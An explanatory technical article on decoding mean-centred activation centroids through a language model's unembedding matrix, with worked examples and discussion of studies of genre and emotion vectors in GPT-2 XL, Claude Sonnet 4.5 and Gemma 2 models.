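# Decoding mean-centred activation centroids through a language model's unembedding matrix

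## What is being averaged, and how does an average become a list of words?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each prediction, it computes a long series of unlabelled intermediate numbers. To find out what a group of these numbers has in common, such as those computed while the model processes a thousand stories about guilt, a researcher can average the group, subtract a more general average, and compare the result with the vectors the model uses to score the entries in its vocabulary. The entries that match best form a list of words, which the researcher reads as a description of the group. The calculation needs no further training and takes a few lines of code. How much the researcher should trust the list depends on how the model turns numbers into words.

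### From text to scores

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, emoji or single characters from rarer scripts. The model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all possible tokens. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model family used in much early work of this kind, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, most of them English. Gemma 2, a family that Google released openly in 2024, has 256,000 tokens from many languages.

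An embedding matrix supplies a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token in the text. In the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, d is 4,608. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 46 of them in that model. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the whole network from this angle. At layer l and position i,

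x_i(l) = x_i(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is called the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means its value at one layer for one token position.

After the last layer the model has to convert its final vector into a prediction. It first applies the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. If u_t is the row for token t, the token's score, or logit, is

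logit(t) = u_t · norm(x_final).

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. For a row of a given length, the logit is highest when the final vector points the same way as the row. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Readouts depend on the tendency of related words to have similar rows. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, expected this similarity because a network should give similar scores to words that could replace each other. They tested the idea on recurrent networks. In a small model trained on the text8 corpus, similarities between output rows had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements of word relatedness on the MEN benchmark, compared with 0.26 for the same model's input embeddings. A vector that matches the row for "guilt" will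 therefore probably match the rows for related words too, so the top of the list may make sense.

Press and Wolf also recommended using a single matrix for both jobs, which is called tying the weights. In a tied model, the row that scores "guilt" as a possible next token is also the vector that represents "guilt" in the input. GPT-2 and Gemma have tied weights. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, list Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models with separate matrices, and note that Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion upward. Tying also varies within the Llama family, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) counts Llama 3.2 among the tied models.

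### The logit lens

Nothing in the multiplication by the unembedding matrix requires a vector from the end of the network. Activations have the same length d at every layer, so one can take a vector from the middle of the stack, skip the remaining layers, and score the vocabulary anyway. Ferrando and colleagues credit this idea to nostalgebraist, the pen name of a blogger who proposed it in 2020 and called it the logit lens. For an activation x(l) from layer l, the usual form is

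lens(t) = u_t · norm(x(l)).

Ferrando and colleagues interpret the output in two ways. The first is as the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer l. The second treats the unembedding matrix as a ready-made classifier with one class per token, which can be used to check how much information about any token is present at any point in the network. The classifier interpretation is more natural for averages, because an average over a thousand stories doesn't correspond to a position in any one text and so has no next token to predict.

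The lens works only to the extent that the middle layers use the same basis as the final layer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so some continuity between layers is likely, but Lopardo and colleagues caution that intermediate vectors often do not share the final layer's basis.

### The procedure in four steps

Suppose a researcher has K categories of text (emotions, say, or genres) and a model whose activations are open to inspection.

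1. **Collect.** Run the model over the texts of each category and record the activations at one chosen layer. If each text is to count once, average over its token positions first, so that it contributes a single vector x.
2. **Average.** For a category c with n vectors, compute the centroid m_c = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n.
3. **Subtract.** Compute an overall mean m, either across all K centroids or over a reference corpus, and take the concept vector v_c = m_c − m.
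4. **Project and rank.** For every token t compute the score s_c(t) = u_t · v_c, and sort the vocabulary by it. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Many researchers print the lowest-scoring ones as well.

In a toy example with two dimensions, the centroids are (9, 4) for guilty stories, (9, 2) for proud ones and (9, 0) for calm ones. The overall mean is (9, 2), so the concept vector for guilt is (0, 2). If the unembedding rows for "guilt", "enormous" and "relax" are (1, 3), (2, 0) and (1, −2), the three tokens score 6, 0 and −4, and "guilt" ranks first. Subtracting the mean sets the first coordinate to zero because it is the same in all three centroids.

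In a real model, the same operation produces one score per vocabulary entry, and the researcher usually looks at five or ten of them. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, five scores are about 0.002 percent of the output.

The formulas leave several choices open, and researchers have made them differently. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to story genres in GPT-2 XL in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied it to emotions in the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Hollowell (2026) repeated the emotion study on Gemma 2 27B, whose weights anyone can download, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

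| Choice | GPT-2 XL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories | 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions | New stories to the same design |
| Token positions | All | From the 50th onward | From the 50th onward |
| Layer | 29 of 48 | About two-thirds of the way through | 31 of 46 |
| Overall mean | A sample of training text | The mean across emotions | The mean across emotions |
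| Normalisation of the vector before projecting | Plain inner product | Unreported | None |

Each row of the table can change the words that come out. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues pooled from the 50th token because they judged that the emotion in a one-paragraph story should be apparent by then; earlier positions would dilute the centroid with scene-setting. They also added a cleaning step between subtraction and projection. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions along which its activations varied most (enough of them to cover half the variance), and removed these directions from every emotion vector. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) has since applied the same method, including the cleaning step, to six Gemma 2 models of three sizes. The two-thirds rule selected layer 17 of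 26 in the smallest size and layer 28 of 42 in the middle size.

### Why read an average

The logit lens already works on single activations, so the detour through an average needs a reason. An activation in the middle of a guilty story carries information about the current word, the grammar of the sentence, the character's name and the likely next token, and any of these can outweigh guilt in the scores. Jorgensen and colleagues put the point as a decomposition. They write each activation as

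x_i = α_i f + b + v_i,

where f is the direction that represents whatever the dataset has in common, α_i is its strength in this instance, b is an offset present in all of the model's activations, and v_i is everything peculiar to instance i. If the v_i are independent of one another and scatter around zero, the law of large numbers makes their average vanish as the sample grows, and the centroid approaches αf + b, with α now the average strength. Subtracting the overall mean is meant to remove b. What survives is a multiple of f, which is the thing the researcher wanted to read.

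Each emotion in the Claude study has 1,200 stories. If the peculiarities of those stories were independent, averaging would shrink their typical size by a factor of about 35, the square root of 1,200.

They are not fully independent, and the argument depends on that assumption. If most of the guilty stories took place at night, the centroid would contain a night component however many stories one added, and the readout might well include "midnight". Averaging removes what varies within a category, but it cannot separate the intended concept from anything else the texts share, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher builds the texts. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, 205,200 in all. Every emotion therefore appears with the same topics in the same proportions, and the subtraction cancels topic to the extent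 that topic and emotion combine additively in the activations.

A more obvious worry is that the readout for guilt contains "guilt" only because the stories do. Hollowell, who reused the original prompt word for word, hand-checked 300 of the new stories. Two failed to depict their emotion clearly, and none used the word for its emotion or an obvious variant. Simple repetition of the word is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for the Gemma vectors. Claude wrote all of the stories by design, so Hollowell limits the claim to emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction.

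### From word categories to activations

Researchers were using averages to represent categories before the language models in question existed. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, worked with GloVe, a method that learns one fixed vector per word from the words that occur near it in a corpus. They sorted 6,559 words into 110 categories such as jobs, cars and metals, and averaged the 300-dimensional vectors in each category. They then multiplied all 50,000 word vectors in the vocabulary by these category centres, which gave each word a score for each category. This multiplication is step four of the procedure, with GloVe vectors in place of the unembedding rows.

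The category centres were the weaker of two methods in that study. Words scored high on many categories at once, which made the scores a poor guide to membership. Şenel and colleagues preferred weights that also take account of how tightly a category's words cluster. These retrieved held-out category members better, even when only the 25 largest of the 300 weights were kept. Two of their examples show what a raw average misses. The jobs words average 0.38 on one dimension and 0.44 on another, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 and −0.05 on those dimensions, so only the second difference is meaningful. On a third dimension, the car words have nearly the same mean as the vocabulary (−0.08 against −0.04) but less than half its spread. Subtracting an overall mean would correct for the vocabulary's baseline in the jobs example but would not capture the narrower spread of the car words. The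 study did not subtract a mean from its category centres, so its results don't show how well a mean-centred version would have done.

Centring language-model activations also draws on earlier work with word vectors. Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath showed in 2018 that subtracting the common mean from word vectors and removing a few dominant directions improves their performance on several tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues cite that work as their direct inspiration. They wanted to steer a model, which means adding a vector to its activations while it runs in order to change its output. They used the token lists as supporting evidence that their vectors had captured the right genre.

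Moving to activations also made the method less certain to work. A category centre in GloVe is an average of word vectors, so we would expect to find the category's words near it. A centroid of activations comes from the middle of a network, while the unembedding rows that score it belong to the end, so the two are not guaranteed to align.

Sometimes the highest-scoring tokens fit the concept very well. For the "guilty" vector of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues report that the top five are "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". The bottom five are "interrupted", "ecc", "calm", "surprisingly" and "sur". "Calm" is a plausible opposite of guilt, but "ecc" and "sur" are pieces of words with no obvious connection to guilt or its opposite.

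## Why subtract the overall mean, and which mean?

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across all 171 emotions from the vector for "guilty" before reading its word list. A raw centroid can give a very different list. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the centroids for fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL all gave the same five words. After they subtracted a mean, each genre gave its own words.

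### What averaging leaves behind

Jorgensen and colleagues treat every activation as containing a shared offset b. Averaging over more texts shrinks the parts specific to individual activations but not b, so they estimate b separately, assuming that the average activation over ordinary training text is close to it.

For the genre experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 stories in each genre, each at most ten lines long. The reference sample was 200 web texts, each under 500 tokens, from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

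The decomposition allows for only one concept, but real activations contain many at once. Let f_1, f_2 and so on be the directions of the concepts, a_j the average strength of concept j in the target texts, and r_j its average strength in the reference texts. Averaging and subtracting then gives

m_c − m ≈ (a_1 − r_1) f_1 + (a_2 − r_2) f_2 + …

Every concept that is stronger or weaker in the target texts than in the reference texts stays in the vector, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. GPT-3.5's fantasy stories differ from web pages in genre, but also in length, in having a plot, and in GPT-3.5's habitual phrasing. Two of the three fantasy stories that Jorgensen and colleagues reproduce open with "In a realm where dreams" and introduce a young girl by name in the same sentence.

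Pooling over token positions weakens the independence assumption further. Jorgensen and colleagues average over all positions, and tokens in the same story share characters and a setting. Two hundred stories of roughly 100 tokens therefore supply about 20,000 activations but far fewer independent samples.

There may also be no single offset to remove. Jorgensen and colleagues cite evidence from Xingyu Cai and others that activations form distinct clusters. If each cluster has its own centre, one overall mean will be slightly wrong for all of them.

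### Three genres, one list

At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the five highest-scoring tokens for the raw fantasy centroid were "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". The raw centroids for science fiction and sports gave the same five tokens in the same order. After Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the training-text mean, the lists were:

- **Fantasy:** "enchanted", "mystical", "magical", "awakened", "sorce"
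- **Science fiction:** "humankind", "humanity", "mankind", "millennia", "interstellar"
- **Sports:** "exhilar", "victorious", "triumph", "cheering", "triumphant"

The raw centroids must already contain the information about genre, since subtracting the same vector from each of them cannot create a difference between them. In the longer lists for layer 40, "enchanted" is already sixth for the raw fantasy centroid, behind "massive", "unthinkable", "enormous", "fateful" and "immense", and centring moves it to first place.

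Centring helps less with sports at layer 1. The top of the raw list is mostly control characters and other unprintable symbols, along with the web fragment "InstoreAndOnline". The centred list contains "clenched", "pounding", "fists" and "roaring", which suit a match. It also contains "flames", "longing" and "loving", so a reader who did not know the category might think it was battle or romance.

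This comparison is small, covering three genres in one model, and readers have to judge for themselves which words fit. But the contrast at layer 29 is hard to dismiss, because both sets of lists came from the same texts, layer and unembedding matrix.

### What the offset contains

This problem is called anisotropy. If a model's activations were spread evenly around zero, two picked at random would usually be close to perpendicular. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, the cosine similarity of two such activations would typically have a magnitude of about 0.025.

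Jorgensen and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between activations from 44 short training texts. In all four sizes of GPT-2, activations were biased in a common direction throughout the residual stream. In the two largest sizes, the bias started small and grew over the first few layers, and in every size it increased again near the end. They also found strong anisotropy in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Anisotropy was much lower, though not zero, in the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2.

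We can estimate the size of the offset from these averages. If we scale every activation to length 1 and average a large sample, the squared length of the resulting mean is approximately the average cosine similarity over all pairs. With an average similarity of 0.49, the mean would be 0.7 times as long as a single activation. A model with low anisotropy has a smaller mean to subtract, so we might expect centring to matter less. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed this explanation for differences between models, but within a model, a layer's anisotropy did not predict whether centring improved their steering results at that layer.

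Work on final-layer vectors suggests that projecting the offset through the unembedding matrix would produce the most common words. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied text embeddings, which are single vectors that stand for whole texts, made by pooling a model's final-layer outputs. When they projected such vectors from Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, the top tokens were mostly frequent words that revealed little about the text.

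Wu and colleagues hypothesise that the activations cluster around an "average token". To construct one, they took token frequencies from an open corpus and solved for the internal vector whose logits best match the logarithms of those frequencies. A model with that vector at its output would give each token a probability of about its overall frequency in text, whatever the context. They removed one direction at a time from this vector and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The largest changes came from removing the directions that the unembedding matrix stretches most and least.

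Removing both groups of directions from real text embeddings improved performance on a standard embedding benchmark by up to 14.1 percent. This supports the view that those directions carry little of what distinguishes one text from another. It supports the hypothesis about the centre only indirectly, because Wu and colleagues built the average token from corpus frequencies and the unembedding matrix, not by averaging activations.

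In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could produce such an offset. They looked for last-layer dimensions whose values are extreme on at least half of all inputs. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, 36 of the 5,120 dimensions qualified. When they set all the other dimensions to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens over 50,000 passages, and predicted "the" 15,272 times. Setting only the 36 to zero lowered accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent and raised the number of different tokens predicted from 7,504 to 11,116.

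A dimension that is far from zero on most inputs will usually have a mean far from zero too, so subtracting the overall mean should remove much of this constant push towards "the". But not every model has this mechanism. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Macocco and colleagues found six outlier dimensions, but removing them barely changed accuracy (48.4 to 48.0 percent). Most last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, which limits how much they can explain about a centroid taken two-thirds of the way through a network.

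The lists from GPT-2 XL do not fit the frequent-word account very well either, since "unthinkable" and "fateful" are not common words. The effect of centring is evidence that they don't come from the melodrama of GPT-3.5's stories. Before the subtraction, "unthinkable" scored higher than "enchanted" for fantasy; afterwards "enchanted" came first and "unthinkable" dropped out of the top five. Subtracting the mean can reverse the order of two tokens only if the mean gives a higher score to the token that falls, so the average of the web texts must also have scored "unthinkable" above "enchanted".

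The offset at layer 29 thus seems to project onto words that are neither frequent nor specific to the stories. Layer 29 is 19 layers from the end, so its vectors may not yet be in a form that the unembedding matrix decodes well. At layer 40, the raw top-fifteen lists for all three genres do include "more", "in" and "very". This would fit a gradual shift towards frequent words, but two layers are weak evidence for a trend.

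### One list of corrections

Without a normalisation step between the subtraction and the unembedding matrix, the effect of centring on the scores is easy to write down. For token t and category c,

s_c(t) = u_t · (m_c − m) = u_t · m_c − u_t · m.

The last term does not depend on the category. A researcher could compute u_t · m once for each token in the vocabulary and subtract the resulting list from every raw readout. Applying the final normalisation to the centroid and the mean separately would complicate this, because it would rescale each by a different amount before the subtraction.

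Take a model with three dimensions and three tokens. The unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for "the", (0.2, 1, 0) for "magic" and (0.2, 0, 1) for "goal". The fantasy centroid is (10, 1, 0) and the sport centroid is (10, 0, 1), so the overall mean is (10, 0.5, 0.5). The scores are:

| Token | Fantasy, raw | Sport, raw | Overall mean | Fantasy, centred | Sport, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
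| "magic" | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "goal" | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

"The" scores highest in both raw readouts because its unembedding row points along the large first coordinate that the centroids share. Centring lowers its score by 10 but lowers each of the other tokens' scores by only 2.5, so "magic" now ranks first for fantasy and "goal" for sport.

Subtracting the overall mean does not change the gap between the two genres' scores for any one token. "Magic" scores 1 point higher for fantasy than for sport before and after centring. Centring matters for ranking different words within one category, but a researcher who only wants to know in which category a given word scores higher can skip it.

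Softmax converts the raw scores and the mean's scores into two sets of probabilities. Sorting tokens by centred score gives the same order as sorting them by the ratio of the first probability to the second. If "the" has a probability of 10 percent under both, its ratio is 1. A token that rises from one in a million under the mean's scores to one in ten thousand under the raw scores has a ratio of 100, so it ranks far above "the" although it remains very improbable. The ranking therefore favours distinctive tokens over likely ones, and a rare token needs only a small absolute increase in probability to reach the top of the list.

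### A description relative to the other categories

In the worked example, the centred fantasy vector is (0, 0.5, −0.5) and the centred sport vector is its exact negative, (0, −0.5, 0.5). The sport list is therefore the fantasy list in reverse and adds no new finding. A low score for "goal" under fantasy means only that the word scores higher for the sports stories.

If fairy tales with a centroid of (10, 1, 0.4) replace the sport stories, the overall mean becomes (10, 1, 0.2) and the fantasy vector becomes (0, 0, −0.2). "Magic" then scores 0, level with "the", and "goal" scores −0.2. The model still represents the fantasy stories in the same way, but "magic" no longer stands out because a concept vector describes how a category differs from its comparison set, and the fairy tales are just as magical.

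The same holds for any number of categories. Suppose that m is the unweighted mean of K centroids. The K concept vectors then sum to zero:

v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K = (m_1 + … + m_K) − K m = 0.

If m is the average of the category centroids, the concept vectors sum to zero. Each vector is therefore the negative of the sum of the others, and any one token's scores add up to zero across the categories. (If m is instead the average over all individual activations and the categories differ in size, the vectors and scores sum to zero once they are weighted by category size.) Either way, no token can score above zero for every category. In the emotion studies, a word such as "feeling" could suit every story in the collection and still not top every emotion's list.

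A little rearrangement shows what each vector compares. If m_rest is the mean of the other K − 1 centroids, then

v_c = ((K − 1) / K) × (m_c − m_rest).

The vector for a category is the difference between its centroid and the average of the other centroids, multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. With two categories the constant is 1/2, so the fantasy vector contains 0.5 where the centroids differ by 1. With 171 emotions the constant is 170/171, so leaving a category out of its own baseline would change almost nothing.

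The five lowest-scoring tokens in Sofroniew and colleagues' list for "sad" include "excited", "excitement" and an exclamation mark. The exclamation mark can score low simply because sad stories push towards it less than the average of 171 emotions does, and that average includes thrilled, furious and terrified characters. Its low score need not mean that the sad vector encodes an aversion to exclamation marks.

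The choice of categories also determines how much each kind of emotion contributes to the mean. When Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten families by the similarity of their vectors in Gemma 2 27B, a family of low moods had 32 members, one of fear and overwhelm had 29, and one of weary lethargy had 4. An unweighted mean counts every emotion word once, so fear gets about seven times as much weight as lethargy. The mean therefore contains more of what the fearful emotions share, and subtracting it removes more of that from their concept vectors. Removing near-synonyms from the list would change the mean and somewhat alter the readouts, even with the same stories.

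Crowding may also partly explain why, as Hollowell found, the shortest vectors belong to diffuse negative emotions such as "troubled", "upset", "distressed" and "bitter". Before cleaning, a concept vector's length is the distance from its centroid to the overall mean, so emotions that resemble many others on the list should have short vectors. Length alone does not affect a ranking. But if every centroid has a similar amount of leftover noise, the noise makes up a larger share of a short vector, so that vector's readout should be less reliable.

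### Which texts should supply the mean?

The mean over categories is a good choice when a study has many categories built to the same design. In the emotion studies, subtracting it removes Claude's prose style, the one-paragraph format and the presence of a character who feels something, which all the stories share. It doesn't work for a single category, because the mean would be that category's own centroid and subtracting it would leave zero.

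A corpus mean works even for one category, and it gives every study that uses the same corpus the same point of comparison. But the concept vector then keeps everything that separates the target texts from the corpus. This is visible at the bottom of the centred lists for GPT-2 XL. At layer 1, the lowest-scoring tokens for fantasy include "USD", "Reply", "Advertisement" and "News", and those for science fiction include "Opinion", "votes" and "Reuters". At layer 40, the sports list ends with "Anyway", "ALSO", "Basically" and "Regarding". These tokens look like the vocabulary of the news sites and comment threads in the reference sample, and they reveal very little about fantasy, science fiction or sport.

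The top words in each list also depend on the baseline. At layer 1, fantasy and science fiction share "Celestial" and "Primordial". If Jorgensen and colleagues had subtracted the mean of the three genres, a word with an equal excess score in two of them would have kept a third of that score, while a word with an excess score in only one would have kept two thirds. The shared words would have dropped relative to words like "elf" and "asteroid". Which list is better depends on whether the researcher wants to know what distinguishes fantasy from web pages or from science fiction.

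Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used a reference that took much less compute. To get a vector for "Jupiter" in Gemma 3 4B, they ran the model on that one word and subtracted the mean activation over 100 assorted words, from "gondola" to "knowledge". They took the method from earlier work by Jack Lindsey. Like Jorgensen and colleagues, they reason that an activation has a component common to all words and a component specific to this one, and that the common component dominates any comparison until it is removed. But they use only one activation per concept, so they can't average out the noise in it.

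Wybitul and colleagues compared words with pictures and used a separate baseline for the pictures, the mean activation for a plain grey image. A pooled mean would have left the general difference between text and images in every vector. The same reasoning supports a separate baseline for each language in a multilingual collection. If the guilt texts are more often in French than the pride texts, a single mean leaves some of the difference between French and English in both concept vectors. Subtracting the French mean from French texts and the English mean from English texts removes that difference, as long as the texts in each language cover the same emotions in the same proportions; otherwise, the French mean will also include the extra guilt in the French texts.

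Subject matter can also affect the comparison, and one remedy is to subtract a mean within each scenario. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, wrote 480 short event descriptions and had Llama 3.2 3B respond to each in six emotions. They subtracted the mean activation of an event's six responses from the activation of each one, then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the global mean.

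When every event has an activation for every emotion, subtracting each event's own mean gives the same centroids as subtracting the mean over categories. If x(g, e) is the activation for event g and emotion e, and x(g) is the mean over the six emotions for that event, then averaging x(g, e) − x(g) over all events gives the centroid for e minus the mean of the six centroids. The later subtraction of a global mean therefore changes nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues would likewise gain nothing from subtracting a separate mean for each of their 100 topics, because every emotion has 12 stories on every topic.

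Matching makes a difference when some cells are empty. Wang and colleagues kept only the responses that expressed the intended emotion, about 99 percent of them. If most of the failures had been fear responses to happy events, the plain centroid for fear would contain fewer happy events than the others, and its concept vector would point partly away from happy events. Subtracting the mean within each event prevents this, at least to the extent that event and emotion contribute additively to the activations.

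### Subtracting a mean or projecting out a direction

Descriptions of centring sometimes mix up two operations. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, extracted vectors for colours and shapes from models that process images. In words, they describe projecting each centroid onto the subspace orthogonal to the global mean. Their equation subtracts the mean instead. The two are

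- **subtraction:** v_c = m_c − m
- **projection:** w_c = m_c − k_c m, where k_c = (m_c · m) / (m · m).

Mean subtraction removes the same vector m from every centroid, while projection removes a multiple k_c of m, chosen for each centroid c so that nothing remains along the direction of m. Projection therefore multiplies the logits of m by k_c before subtracting them from the centroid's scores.

In the worked example, k_c is 1 for both genres, so subtraction and projection give the same result. They differ when the offset is stronger in one category than in another. If the sport centroid is changed to (12, 0, 1) and fantasy stays at (10, 1, 0), the mean is (11, 0.5, 0.5) and subtraction gives (1, −0.5, 0.5) for sport. "The" scores 1 and "goal" 0.7, so "the" ranks first again. Projection gives approximately (0.00, −0.55, 0.45), with "goal" at 0.46 and "the" at almost 0.

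Projection looks better here because I set up the example so that the extra 2 in the first coordinate is meaningless. If the categories do differ along the direction of the mean, projection deletes that difference too. The overall mean of 171 emotions probably has some emotional content, because the list covers emotions unevenly. Projection would remove that content from any emotion that shares it.

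The cleaning step in the emotion studies is also a projection, but it removes the principal components of emotionally neutral text, the directions along which such text varies most. Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced their vectors even after they subtracted the mean. This is expected, because subtracting the mean over emotions removes only what all the emotions share equally. If angry stories contain more dialogue than sad ones, some of the difference between dialogue and narration will remain in the vectors. They report that the cleaning reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in their measurements and that their qualitative findings also hold without it.

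In Gemma 2 27B, projecting out the components removed 18 percent of the variance of the raw emotion vectors. Hollowell built these components from 500 neutral dialogues that Claude wrote on the same 100 topics as the stories.

A later experiment by Hollowell shows that such a step can uncover emotional content but also remove some of it. The experiment used vectors built from the models' embedding tables, without running any layers. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, the main axis of variation among the raw emotion vectors had a correlation of only 0.03 to 0.07 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). Removing the top three neutral components raised this to about 0.5. But in all six models, the correlation between the second axis and ratings of arousal (how activated an emotion is) fell, from a range of 0.19 to 0.33 to a range of 0.13 to 0.18.

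Hollowell suspects that the neutral components mostly encode word frequency, text length and formatting, but did not measure their content. The fall in the arousal correlations is a reason to compare raw and cleaned readouts before trusting either. Agitated and calm stories may well differ in sentence length and punctuation. If so, removing the formatting would also remove some of the arousal signal.

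Projecting out the principal components of activations on neutral texts also does not replace subtracting a mean. Principal component analysis normally centres its data first, so the components capture how neutral texts differ from one another and can miss the offset those texts share. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the emotion study to two smaller open models, with nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral texts. It describes averaging the activations for each emotion and projecting out the neutral components, but not subtracting a mean over emotions.

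In the worked example, suppose the neutral texts all have 10 in the first coordinate and vary only in the third. The single component to remove is then the third coordinate. Removing it leaves the fantasy centroid (10, 1, 0) unchanged, so "the" still outscores "magic" by 10 to 3. This does not affect the main analyses of van der Ben and colleagues, because they applied principal component analysis to the emotion vectors, which centred them. Anyone who wanted to turn the same vectors into word lists would have to subtract the mean first.

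## What does the projection measure, and what changes when the weights are tied?

Subtracting a mean determines which vector is projected, but the readout also depends on the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the concept vector, so it depends on both the row's length and how well its direction matches the vector. In a model with tied weights, each row is also its token's input embedding, so words from the source texts can reach the top of the list more directly.

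### Row length and direction

The score of token t can be split into three factors:

s_c(t) = u_t · v_c = |u_t| × |v_c| × cos θ_t

Here |u_t| is the length of the token's row, |v_c| is the length of the concept vector, and θ_t is the angle between them. Since |v_c| is the same for every token, it can't affect the order of the list, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) proves. A token's rank therefore depends only on |u_t| and cos θ_t.

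Suppose the concept vector has length 1. A row of length 3 with a cosine of 0.10 scores 0.30, while a row of length 1 with a cosine of 0.25 scores 0.25. The longer row ranks higher even though its cosine is less than half as large. The same happens at the bottom of the list, where a row of length 3 with a cosine of −0.10 ranks below a row of length 1 with a cosine of −0.25, so long rows tend to fill both ends of the list.

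A rough calculation shows how much row length can matter with a large vocabulary. In the 4,608 dimensions of Gemma 2 27B, the cosines between a fixed vector and randomly oriented rows would have a standard deviation of about 0.015, and the largest of 256,000 such cosines would be about 0.07. If one row in a hundred were three times as long as the others, the largest cosine among those 2,560 long rows would be about 0.05, which their length would triple to a score of about 0.15. An ordinary row would need a cosine above 0.15 to outrank that, about ten standard deviations above the mean. Real rows don't point in random directions, so these numbers are only a guide.

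In some models, the longest rows mostly belong to tokens that the model is unlikely to generate. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports this for GPT-2 small. Many of these tokens are under-trained, meaning they occurred so rarely in training that their rows carry little meaning, though some under-trained tokens have short rows. Yamagiwa and colleagues then projected every row onto the directions that each attention head reads or writes. The rank correlation between a row's length before and after projection averaged 0.73, so the longest rows tended to look most relevant to every head. When they divided each row by its length before projecting it, the correlation changed to −0.39, so normalising the rows may help keep meaningless tokens out of readouts.

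The pattern is not the same in every model. Lopardo and colleagues compared row length with token frequency in OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. Row length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their English sample, then decreased for the most common tokens. This was early in training, so the finished model may differ. It is probably worth plotting a new model's row lengths before reading its token lists.

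Using the cosine instead of the dot product removes the effect of length, but it also changes what is measured. If a researcher added v_c to the vector that enters the unembedding matrix, the logit of token t would change by exactly u_t · v_c. Sofroniew and colleagues describe their lists as the direct effects of the emotion vectors on the logits. Row length is part of that effect because the model computes logits with unnormalised rows. The cosine measures only how well the directions agree, which is arguably closer to what a reader wants from a description of a group of activations.

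The choice between dot products and cosines sometimes makes little difference. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes an experiment that splits familiar words into artificial pieces and tests whether the activation at the last piece matches the input embedding of the whole word. The two measures gave similar results, with the most matches in the middle layers. But each trial had one known correct word, so the experiment can't show how many irrelevant tokens would reach the top five because their rows are long when no correct word is known in advance.

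### Subtracting the average row

The rows of an unembedding matrix often share a common direction, just as activations do. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.518 between a row and the mean of all the rows. Subtracting the average row from the matrix doesn't change a ranking by dot product, even though subtracting the overall mean from activations changes the readout a lot.

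Let ū be the average of all V rows, and replace each row u_t with u_t − ū. The new score is

(u_t − ū) · v_c = u_t · v_c − ū · v_c.

The last term doesn't contain t, so it shifts every token's score by the same amount and doesn't change their order. Subtracting the mean activation, by contrast, changes each token's score by a different amount.

The softmax probabilities also stay the same, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by the same factor. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) gives this proof for exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding could swap the order of two tokens with almost identical scores.

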